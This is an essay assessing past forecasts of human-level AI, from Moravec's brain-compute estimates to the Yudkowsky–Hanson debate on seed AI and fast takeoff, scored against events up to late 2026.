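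Bostrom gave more attention to software than the others did. He argued that the brain's cortex starts out as a flexible, general-purpose learner, and cited an experiment in which researchers rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains and that area became sensitive to visual features. If he was right about the cortex, programmers would need to copy only a few learning rules and a rough initial structure. He made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about both by 2012.

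He doubted that backpropagation would be enough. This algorithm trains a neural network by working backwards from its errors to adjust each weight, and in 1998 it worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of weights.

In his abstract, Bostrom says he will present "the case for" superhuman AI in the first third of this century, which readers could easily mistake for a prediction. In 2008 he added a note saying that one could also make a case against it, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

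### Legg's long-held forecast

By the end of 2009, Shane Legg thought hardware was no longer the obstacle. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he predicted that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and wrote that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. More computing power would still help, because researchers would have better tools for finding algorithms and could use less efficient algorithms.

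For ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He now turned this into a probability distribution, with 2025 as the most likely year, a mean of 2028, and a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it.

In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that such a narrow range needed a good explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed, and named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as one of them. Legg answered that few people followed all three of neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends, and that the few he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted that his sample was quite likely biased. Shulman's argument seems stronger, since people who study all three subjects probably do so because they already expect AGI fairly soon.

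Legg has hardly changed his forecast since 2009. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he saw a 50% chance by 2028 of minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. He expected full AGI, which includes achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. In November 2026, he provisionally estimated a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, which is slightly more optimistic than his 2009 forecast.

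### Predicted and actual hardware

Most of the hardware predictions were good, and two of Moravec's were much too cautious:

| Prediction | Operations a second | Predicted year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988), supercomputer | 10¹³ | 2010 | Early 2000s |
| Moravec (1988), $10,000 computer | 10¹³ | 2020 or 2030 | About 2009 |
| Moravec (1998), $1,000 computer | 10¹⁴ | Before 2030 | About 2025 |
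| Bostrom (1998), supercomputer | 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom (1998), supercomputer | 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil (2001), $1,000 computer | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 | Short by a factor of about 100 |
| Legg (2009), supercomputer | 10¹⁸ | 2020 | 2022 |

The result for 2009 comes from Legg's post, which mentions a PC with two high-end graphics cards that did about 10 trillion (10¹³) calculations a second. The result for 2025 depends on what counts as a calculation. A graphics card that Nvidia sold for $999 that year does about 56 trillion ordinary calculations a second, but well over 100 trillion of the less precise kind that neural networks mostly use. The card is also only one part of a computer.

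Moravec's forecast was much less accurate for memory. He noticed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and estimated that the brain held about 100 million megabytes. The $999 card has 16,000 megabytes, about 1/6,000 of that. The shortfall matters because a large language model has to fit in memory to run at a useful speed.

The method's weakness is its assumption about software. Supercomputers passed Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power in the early 2000s and his 1998 estimate in 2005, when no program could hold an ordinary conversation. Bostrom recorded the 2005 event in a postscript and observed that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. By 2009, AI researchers could buy PCs that performed Moravec's original 10 trillion calculations a second, but it took another decade or more to get anything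 like general ability. Moravec could reply that researchers didn't have the earlier supercomputers to experiment with, but that wouldn't explain the delay after 2009.

### Training, data and algorithms

A computer that matched Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴ calculations a second, turned out to be roughly fast enough to run an impressive language model but far too slow to train one. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and does about two calculations with each weight for every token. Such a computer could therefore produce nearly 300 tokens a second, if it had enough memory. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ calculations, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander. The same computer would have needed more than 30 years to do that many.

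Later models take much more computing to train. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Alexander, the computing used in frontier training grows 3.6-fold a year. Six years of that growth would bring a 2026 model to about 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, or roughly 70,000 years of work for Moravec's machine. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Jensen Huang. If each chip does around 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations a second, together they would do about 10²⁰, equal to a million brains by Moravec's estimate or 5,000 by Kurzweil's.

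Moravec recognized that training and running were different. He expected factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the learning and copy the results into every robot. This is very close to how companies now train and distribute AI models. But a factory computer that powerful would still need about 70 years for a training run on the scale of those in 2026.

He also wrongly concluded that AI would have to wait for cheap machines, because nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. But his own account of copying implied that one expensive training run could supply any number of machines. Companies eventually saw that this made it worth spending far more than $20 million, and general ability appeared first in data centres rather than home computers.

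None of these forecasters predicted where the training data would come from. Bostrom thought sensory input would be easy to get, because cameras and microphones could supply plenty of it. Language models instead learned mostly from text that people had written, and a researcher with the right hardware in 1990 would have found very little of that text online.

Better algorithms have recently mattered about as much as extra hardware. Epoch AI's figures imply that each year developers need only a third as much computing as the year before to get the same result. Over six years, this reduces the computing needed by a factor of about 700. The amount of computing that AI requires therefore changes over time, and a fixed estimate of the brain's computing power does not account for that change.

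Even so, Moravec was right about his main disagreement with McCarthy. AI systems became more general as developers trained them with more computing power, and nobody had to find a complete theory of intelligence first. Moravec also expected learning to replace hand-written rules as machines got faster, as he had already seen happen in programs that read printed text. McCarthy was right that ideas were missing, but researchers needed large computers to find out which ideas worked.

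### How the forecasts stand at the end of 2026

| Forecast | Date | Target | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: robots rival people by 2050 | Still open | Not met, especially for physical skills | Mostly right |
| Kurzweil: human level by 2029, singularity in 2045 | Still open | Short Turing test passed, the rest not met | Mostly wrong |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence, 2005–2030 | Still open | Not met | AI is well ahead of his other routes |
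| Bostrom: a case for superintelligence by 2033 | Still open | Not met | Mostly wrong |
| Legg: AGI in 2025, or 2028 on average | 2025 too early, 2028 still open | Close | Partly right |

These dates may well prove more accurate than those AI researchers gave in surveys. Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey put HLMI at 2061. Legg's target is easier to reach than HLMI, but his date still looks much more realistic. His forecast and the others can't yet be judged fully correct, because dates still in the future may prove too early.

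Whether Kurzweil's 2029 forecast comes true will depend partly on which version of the Turing test is used. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version, but Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires a machine to pass two-hour interviews. That might be long enough for interviewers to identify a system that can't retain a correction.

Vinge's forecast has the least time left to meet such a demanding target. AI systems do some mathematics better than almost anyone, but superhuman intelligence in his sense would leave people unable to follow events, let alone direct them. VentureBeat concluded in November 2026, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that we are not yet in a "post-human Singularity".

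Kurzweil and Bostrom both wrongly expected engineers to learn how the brain works and then copy it. The basic idea of neural networks came from the brain, but developers improved them mostly by experimenting on large computers. Legg came closer. He doubted that neuroscientists would explain the cortex in time to be useful, and guessed that machine-learning researchers would build a good enough substitute within ten years. He named several candidates, including deep belief networks. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was not among them, but it appeared within the ten years, in 2017.

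Moravec predicted the order in which abilities would arrive unusually well. He pictured human skills as a landscape that slowly floods as computers improve. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. AI has since proved famous theorems but still struggles to control a humanoid robot. Conversation is the main exception, because language models learned to converse before robots could reliably handle everyday objects.

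### Yudkowsky's objection to brain comparisons

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used a much more careful version of the method in her "biological anchors" report to estimate when AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier post by Alexander, explains that she started with the brain's computation, estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network of that size, and adjusted for better algorithms. She also used several other anchors, including all the computation that animals' nervous systems had done during evolution, nearly all of it in tiny worms. Her central date was in the 2050s.

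Yudkowsky thought the correction did not help. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they know very little about the other two and can't infer them from the brain, because evolution built it in a completely different way. He compared the method to noticing that the brain uses about 20 watts and predicting AGI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Everyone can see that this is absurd, he argued, because they know that brains and computers use energy very differently, and brains and AI systems use computation just as differently.

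This is a strong objection to reading a date off the graph. Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power without any AI arriving. Moravec's defenders could say that evolution produced the brain without foresight, so engineers with as much computing power should be able to find a design that works. Yudkowsky answered that, by the same reasoning, supercomputers should already do better at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

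Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacked assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly did not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended a more modest use of the comparison. A forecaster who thinks AGI is unlikely to need more computing than some very generous estimate can use that estimate to get a rough latest date, without claiming to know how much AGI will really need. This seems reasonable, although it still assumes that the missing ideas will be found by then.

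Later events supported parts of both positions. Alexander points out that progress since 2020 came largely from more computing, and that no change of approach has been radical enough to make Cotra's measurements meaningless. Cotra was also close on how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper. But Yudkowsky's claim that AGI would probably come sooner than her 2050s date now looks right.

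Her main error was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. She had relied mostly on one study of image recognition, and had warned readers that this was the part she had researched least. Because of this and smaller errors, she expected the useful power of AI training to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Alexander puts the total growth her model required at around a trillionfold, which takes about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one.

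When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. This suggests that a brain-based estimate can give a plausible answer if the forecaster also measures how quickly algorithms improve, which Moravec and Kurzweil did not attempt. But the corrected model benefits from hindsight, so the result doesn't prove that it can make accurate predictions.

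### The scoring of Kurzweil's other predictions

Kurzweil's supporters often cite his record as a reason to trust his dates for AI. He reviewed 147 of his own predictions and counted 115 as entirely correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by only a year or two. Together these make up 86% of the predictions he reviewed.

Independent scorers have judged Kurzweil's predictions much more harshly than he did. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports volunteers' assessments of the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book. A little over 40% of the verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", and about as many were "false" or "weakly false". Armstrong and colleagues considered this surprisingly good, but found Kurzweil's self-assessment very inaccurate. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's 2019 predictions,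 the volunteers judged more than half of them false.

The engineer Dan Luu put the accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions at only 7%. He scored a list from Wikipedia that an article praising the 86% record had cited. That list differs from Kurzweil's 147 predictions and from those Armstrong's volunteers assessed, so some of the difference in scores comes from the choice of predictions.

Much of the rest comes from how generously one reads the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He later defended this as correct because people carried computers in their shirt pockets, wore small music players as pins and had processors in their hearing aids. A stricter reader would object that a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the shirt, that a hearing aid is not a personal computer, and that few people in 2009 wore one. "False"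 seems the fairer verdict, because the date was part of the prediction. A scorer who cares mainly about the general direction might still call it weakly true, since smartwatches became common several years later.

Kurzweil also applied his accelerating curves outside computing. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual increase would be more than a year. Luu found that the real increase was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of acceleration. The price of computing, by contrast, has fallen exponentially for about a century. Kurzweil's wrong predictions about medicine and clothing are therefore only weak evidence against his date for human-level AI, just as correct ones would have been only weak evidence for it.

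## Forecasts by the advocates of seed AI

Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates for human-level AI on when computers would match the brain's computing power. People who expected a seed AI based theirs on a theory of how the machine would work or improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky published the most definite dates in this group. He intended to build the machine himself, so some of his dates are predictions, some are work schedules, and some seem to be both.

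### From 2021 to 2008

Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in *Sites* (1996), a message to a mailing list. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduces the essay's central calculation, which starts from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years. Yudkowsky changed the interval to two years of work, and then to two years as experienced by whoever does the work. While people design the chips, all three versions give the same result. Once machines take over the design, a machine that thinks twice as fast does two years of work in one year.

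After AI reaches human level, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months and so on, which adds up to four years. Solomonoff had used the same series in 1985. Yudkowsky used the computing speeds of the time and an estimate of the brain's processing power to calculate a date of 2021 for the singularity, so he must have expected human-level machines in about 2017.

The machines in this calculation design faster chips but never rewrite their own code. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* describes it as hardware extrapolation plus a simple model of recursive hardware improvement. Like Moravec, Yudkowsky assumed that suitable software would be available. He also assumed, as Solomonoff had, that each doubling of speed would need as much thought as the last, which has not been true of chip research. In 2021 people were still designing the chips, and no AI could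 have replaced them.

His later dates had a different basis:

| Year of statement | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2021 | Faster chips, with machines doing the research |
| 1999 | 2020 as an estimate, 2010 or 2005 as a target | A seed AI built by an open-source industry |
| Some time before 2001 | 2025 | Computers reaching 10¹⁷ operations a second |
| 2001 | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | A seed AI built by a small private team |

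Yudkowsky wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that the target of 2010 was the probable deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies, not the most likely date, so it should not count as a failed forecast about AI. He mainly meant nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, which he thought someone would almost certainly misuse. His guess that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 was a forecast that proved wrong. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he recalled that his 1999 estimate for AI itself was 2020.

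In January 2001, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that his date had moved from 2025 to 2008. Fehlinger (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*, was delighted, because 2008 would come before he had paid off his mortgage, and asked about the reasons. Yudkowsky advised him not to rely on escaping the mortgage, since the range still went up to 2020, and explained what had changed:

- He had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had previously imagined the whole human race pooling its computing power.
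- He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.
- Nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and so, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science and commercial AI.
- He had started to ask what he needed to do before the singularity, and by when.

The last of these is a reason to plan for an early date, but it isn't evidence that the date will be early.

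Yudkowsky based the cut in required computing power on the slowness of neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second. He argued that the brain has to use enormous numbers of them at once to do what a fast chip could do one step at a time. A spreadsheet would also need massively parallel hardware if it ran on 200-hertz processors. But a fast chip still has to carry out all the operations that the brain does in parallel, unless many of them are unnecessary. Yudkowsky did not show how many are. When another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, asked for a write-up and evidence, he suggested that she write it up herself if she liked the idea.

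The cut lowered his figure for the brain from 10¹⁷ operations a second to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴, close to Moravec's estimates. Hardware of that speed arrived on time, but the forecast failed because nobody had a design that would turn such a computer into a seed AI.

Atkins also asked where the development and funding plans were. Yudkowsky replied that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down. The Singularity Institute still had to get tax-exempt status, work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start, raise money, and find and hire the engineers.

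Later in 2001, the Institute's best guess was that its AI would pass the human level "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes this forecast in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). The Institute said that this was only a guess and that it depended heavily on funding. Its funding stayed small, which partly excuses the error, but companies with far more money had not built such a system by 2020 either. Yudkowsky's earlier date of 2025, which he had come to consider ridiculously late, was more accurate than this forecast.

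### Flare and the small team

In his 1999 plan, Yudkowsky had instead assumed that the work would take many people, because a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. He wanted volunteers to develop the core of the AI as open-source software, and companies to build an industry around it. The AI would make software cheaper to write and debug, and the profits would pay for better AI.

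After the Institute's creation in July 2000, he added a note saying that much of the plan was obsolete and that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private research team to do the job with fewer resources. He kept the industry as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected. The fallback has matched later events much more closely than the plan that replaced it. AI companies now sell coding agents and use them to build their next models, although most of the leading models are not open source.

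The Singularity Institute launched a project in July 2001 to create a programming language, Flare, for the small team. Its *Goals of Flare* (2001) begins with the heading "Earth needs Flare". Flare's designers expected to use it to solve problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other language.

Flare would store each program as a tree of labelled parts in XML, a text format. In LISP, the language AM worked in, a program is a list, and an item's meaning often depends on its position, so inserting something can change the meaning of its neighbours. In Flare, each part's role would depend on its name, so an AI could attach notes to its own code without breaking it.

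The designers described how an AI would use these notes. For example, one note could say that a function must have no side effects on the rest of the program, and another could contain a set of tests. The AI would modify the function, check that it still had no side effects, and use the tests to measure the result. Later programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine use a similar loop, but the designers had nothing like a language model to propose useful changes. They estimated that at least nine-tenths of self-improving AI was cognitive science and had very little to do with programming languages.

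The Singularity Institute (2001) hoped to start coding Flare, its planned programming language, in late August. It thought the AI project would probably begin before Flare was ready, and that it would then have to write the prototype in Python, which later became the usual language for training neural networks. Flare never became a working language. According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of an encyclopedia article, the Institute dropped Flare to concentrate on making AI friendly.

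On his website, Yudkowsky now describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". Elsewhere he has asked readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This is a good reason not to attribute the old dates to him today, but they still belong in a record of forecasts. He kept the idea of a small team for longer than he kept the dates. In 2005 he told prospective programmers that the Institute's newer theory of AI might let the project manage with fewer people, who would have to be brilliant.

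### The debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky's long debate with the economist Robin Hanson began in late 2008 as a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself until it can undercut most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often improve one another, but by his count this had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy no more than three times in history.

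The nearest real example Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood what computers would become long before most people did. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because an effective tool needs not only a few key insights but also "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use tools.

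Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", meaning the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or structure. Engelbart's team could build a better mouse, but it still had the same brains to design the next one. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea, and did not see why AI systems would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. They disagreed about whether improving the designer is fundamentally different from improving the designer's tools. Baum had raised much the same doubt about strong and weak self-improvement.

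At the live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for the scenario he tended to imagine. In this scenario, a programming team much like others of the time finds some deep new insights, combines them with published ones, and works in its basement until it has an AI that can reprogram itself. He gave several reasons for thinking a small team could do this. The human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and the brain did not look very complicated to him compared with a computer operating system. He also attributed the large gap between human and chimpanzee achievements to a small difference in architecture. He argued that there is no branch of science in which chimpanzees do better because they have more relevant knowledge.

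Hanson thought that knowledge and skills, which he called content, mattered much more. One of his posts, "I Heart Cyc", praised Lenat's project after EURISKO, in which people entered everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. The two men also expected very different things from the outside world:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the breakthrough? | A small team with a few deep insights and modest computing | Many organisations that copy, buy and trade parts |
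| What makes AI capable? | Mostly architecture, the basic design of the mind | Mostly accumulated content |
| Where does growth happen? | Suddenly, in one place | Across much of the economy |
| How general is one system? | Able to work on almost anything | More specialised, and useful in combination with others |

### How the claims have fared

Hanson was clearly right about resources, since building current AI systems takes far more than a project in a basement could have. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, puts 2026 spending on AI infrastructure, which pays for data centres full of chips, at $650–700 billion. Developers also train the models on a large share of all the text people have put online.

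Yudkowsky was partly right about the importance of insights. Eight researchers, mostly at Google, introduced the transformer in a single paper in 2017, and nearly every leading language model since has used a version of it. But the researchers published the idea, rivals adopted it, and general ability appeared only after companies had spent heavily on training. Algorithms have since improved steadily, which looks more like the accumulation of small insights that Hanson described than a single breakthrough, though a few ideas may account for much of the improvement.

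The dispute over architecture and content is harder to judge. Language models get most of their knowledge from training data, as Hanson would have expected. But developers found an architecture that could absorb content in bulk, whereas Cyc's builders collected facts and skills one at a time. This fits Yudkowsky's view better, since he had insisted that an AI should form its own concepts.

His argument from the genome was also half right. The program that defines a language model is short, like a genome, so the design of a general learner need not be long, but that doesn't mean the learner needs little data or computing. The comparison with chimpanzees is also incomplete. Architecture may explain only part of the difference in achievement, because a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and a child learns from thousands of years of accumulated culture.

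So far, growth has been spread among competitors, as Hanson expected. In the debate, he said that leaked secrets, shared standards and dependence on one another's products keep competitors close together, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices, or a prize that helps the winner win again, lets the leader pull ahead. AI companies use similar neural networks, hire one another's staff and learn from published research. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reached high scores on ARC-AGI-3 within a few months of one another.

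These companies resemble UberTool in some ways. Anthropic uses Claude to help build the next Claude, and withholds details that might help its rivals. But UberTool would have kept its best tools private until it could take over, whereas AI companies sell powerful models to the public. The effect on the pace of progress has also been modest by the standards of the debate. METR found that the pace roughly doubled at Anthropic. When Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on the size of the jump he had in mind, Yudkowsky thought it at least plausible that an AI with nanotechnology could increase economic output by a factor of 10^20 in little more than a week.

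The evidence on generality favours Yudkowsky. The same model can write a contract, prove a theorem and learn an unfamiliar video game, and companies don't build it by combining a language module from one firm with a mathematics module from another. Some trade in parts does exist, since companies often add search tools and other software to the model, but the general ability is in one network.

Hanson also thought human-level machines were more likely to come from brain emulation, in which engineers scan a person's brain and run a copy of it on a computer. Nobody is close to doing that, so his view of how industries share innovations has been more accurate than his view of the machines themselves.

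Neither man's record is much evidence about recursive self-improvement yet. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on an AI that takes over its own development, but people still choose most research directions and decide which results to trust.

### Garfinkel's assessment and the replies

In 2022, Garfinkel used this history to argue that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He counted the forecasts about nanotechnology and the Institute's AI as clear misses. He considered Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson badly overconfident, though not yet proved wrong.

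He thought Yudkowsky had taken the AI research of the time as his model. Someone who thinks of AI as a program that people write will expect improvements to come from better code, which needs little computing, while someone who thinks of it as a network that people train will expect them to need data and chips. This explains the failure of the 2001 plan well, but it explains less about Yudkowsky's expectation of one general system, which he got right despite the same outlook.

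Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller review would surely make a better impression. He had not properly read *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, and thought there was around a 50% chance that he would eventually want to correct something. He made a small mistake in presenting the basement scenario as part of the 2008 debate, since Yudkowsky described it at the live debate three years later. The later date slightly helps Garfinkel's case, because it shows that the idea lasted.

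Defenders of Yudkowsky answered that he was about 20 when he made the early forecasts, that he had labelled the 2001 date a guess, and that he had long since disowned the work. Garfinkel had anticipated the point about age, arguing that people's style of thinking in their early twenties tends to persist. Youth seems a reasonable excuse for the dates of 1999 and 2001, but not for the small-team plan of 2005 or the scenario of 2011, when Yudkowsky was in his thirties.

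The complaint about cherry-picking is stronger. Five bad predictions show that someone can be overconfident, but nobody can calculate how often he is right without the good ones too. The same critics objected that such a list would make almost any prominent thinker look bad. Garfinkel's conclusion withstands this objection only because he just needed to show that the record was mixed, and the two clear misses are enough for that.

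A further reply is that the early worriers were right to take AI seriously, and that this matters more than whether their dates were right. Matthews, a former journalist, attended a conference in 2015 where many people were preoccupied with AI, and wrote an article arguing that a technology that did not exist was distracting them. In 2026 he wrote that he had been wrong. The people he met had expected AI to improve quickly and perhaps to transform society, while most computer scientists, businesses and governments paid it little attention. He now gives that community's predictions much more weight, though he works for a foundation with close ties to it.

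This is evidence of good judgement, and Yudkowsky deserves some of the credit, since he had been saying since the 1990s that AI would matter. But Matthews's examples of accurate forecasting come from other people, such as Ajeya Cotra and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who based their predictions largely on trends in computing and model performance. In 2024, Aschenbrenner projected that AI infrastructure spending would be $520 billion in 2026, which turned out to be too low. Their success doesn't support the theory that a small team would write a seed AI.

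Generality also came sooner than Hanson's view suggested. If AI had advanced mainly by accumulating specialised content, there would probably have been decades of separate products for law, programming and translation before anything could do all three. Chatbots could do all three within 15 years of the debate. Critics who remember only that Hanson was right about computing power give him too much credit on this point.

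### What only full automation would settle

The 2008 date was wrong, and the first broadly capable systems did not come from a small team with modest computing. The claim about sudden, local growth is still untested, because Yudkowsky expected that growth to begin when an AI could do the work of its own designers. Full automation of AI research would test it.

Today's close competition between AI companies is weaker evidence than it looks about competition after they automate their research. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and automating its research makes its progress ten times as fast. By the time the rival automates its own research three months later, the leader has made 30 months of progress at the old pace. If the rival can copy the method after one month, the leader has made only ten months' worth. The gap therefore depends on how much automation speeds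 up research and how soon rivals can copy the method, and nobody has observed either under full automation. A shortage of chips could also keep the speed-up far below tenfold.

Yudkowsky's view would gain support if the first company to automate its research pulled steadily ahead of rivals with similar computing power. Hanson's would gain support if rivals kept catching up within months, or if the leader still depended on outside suppliers, customers and ideas. A fast but widely shared acceleration is also possible, and would make both partly right.

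In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes defends something close to the basement scenario. He thinks that a fairly simple core of intelligence remains undiscovered, and that once researchers find it, they will need very little further work to get from an unimpressive system to a superintelligence. He thinks this jump would be sharp and local even without recursive self-improvement. His rough guess is that AGI is 5 to 25 years away. He did not count the language models of 2025 as AGI, partly because none could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

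Byrnes expects a different kind of system, so the success of large models doesn't refute him. But it does remove one argument for his view, that nothing else seemed to be working. If language models automate AI research before anyone finds the simple core he expects, they may find it themselves, using far more computing power than would fit in a basement.
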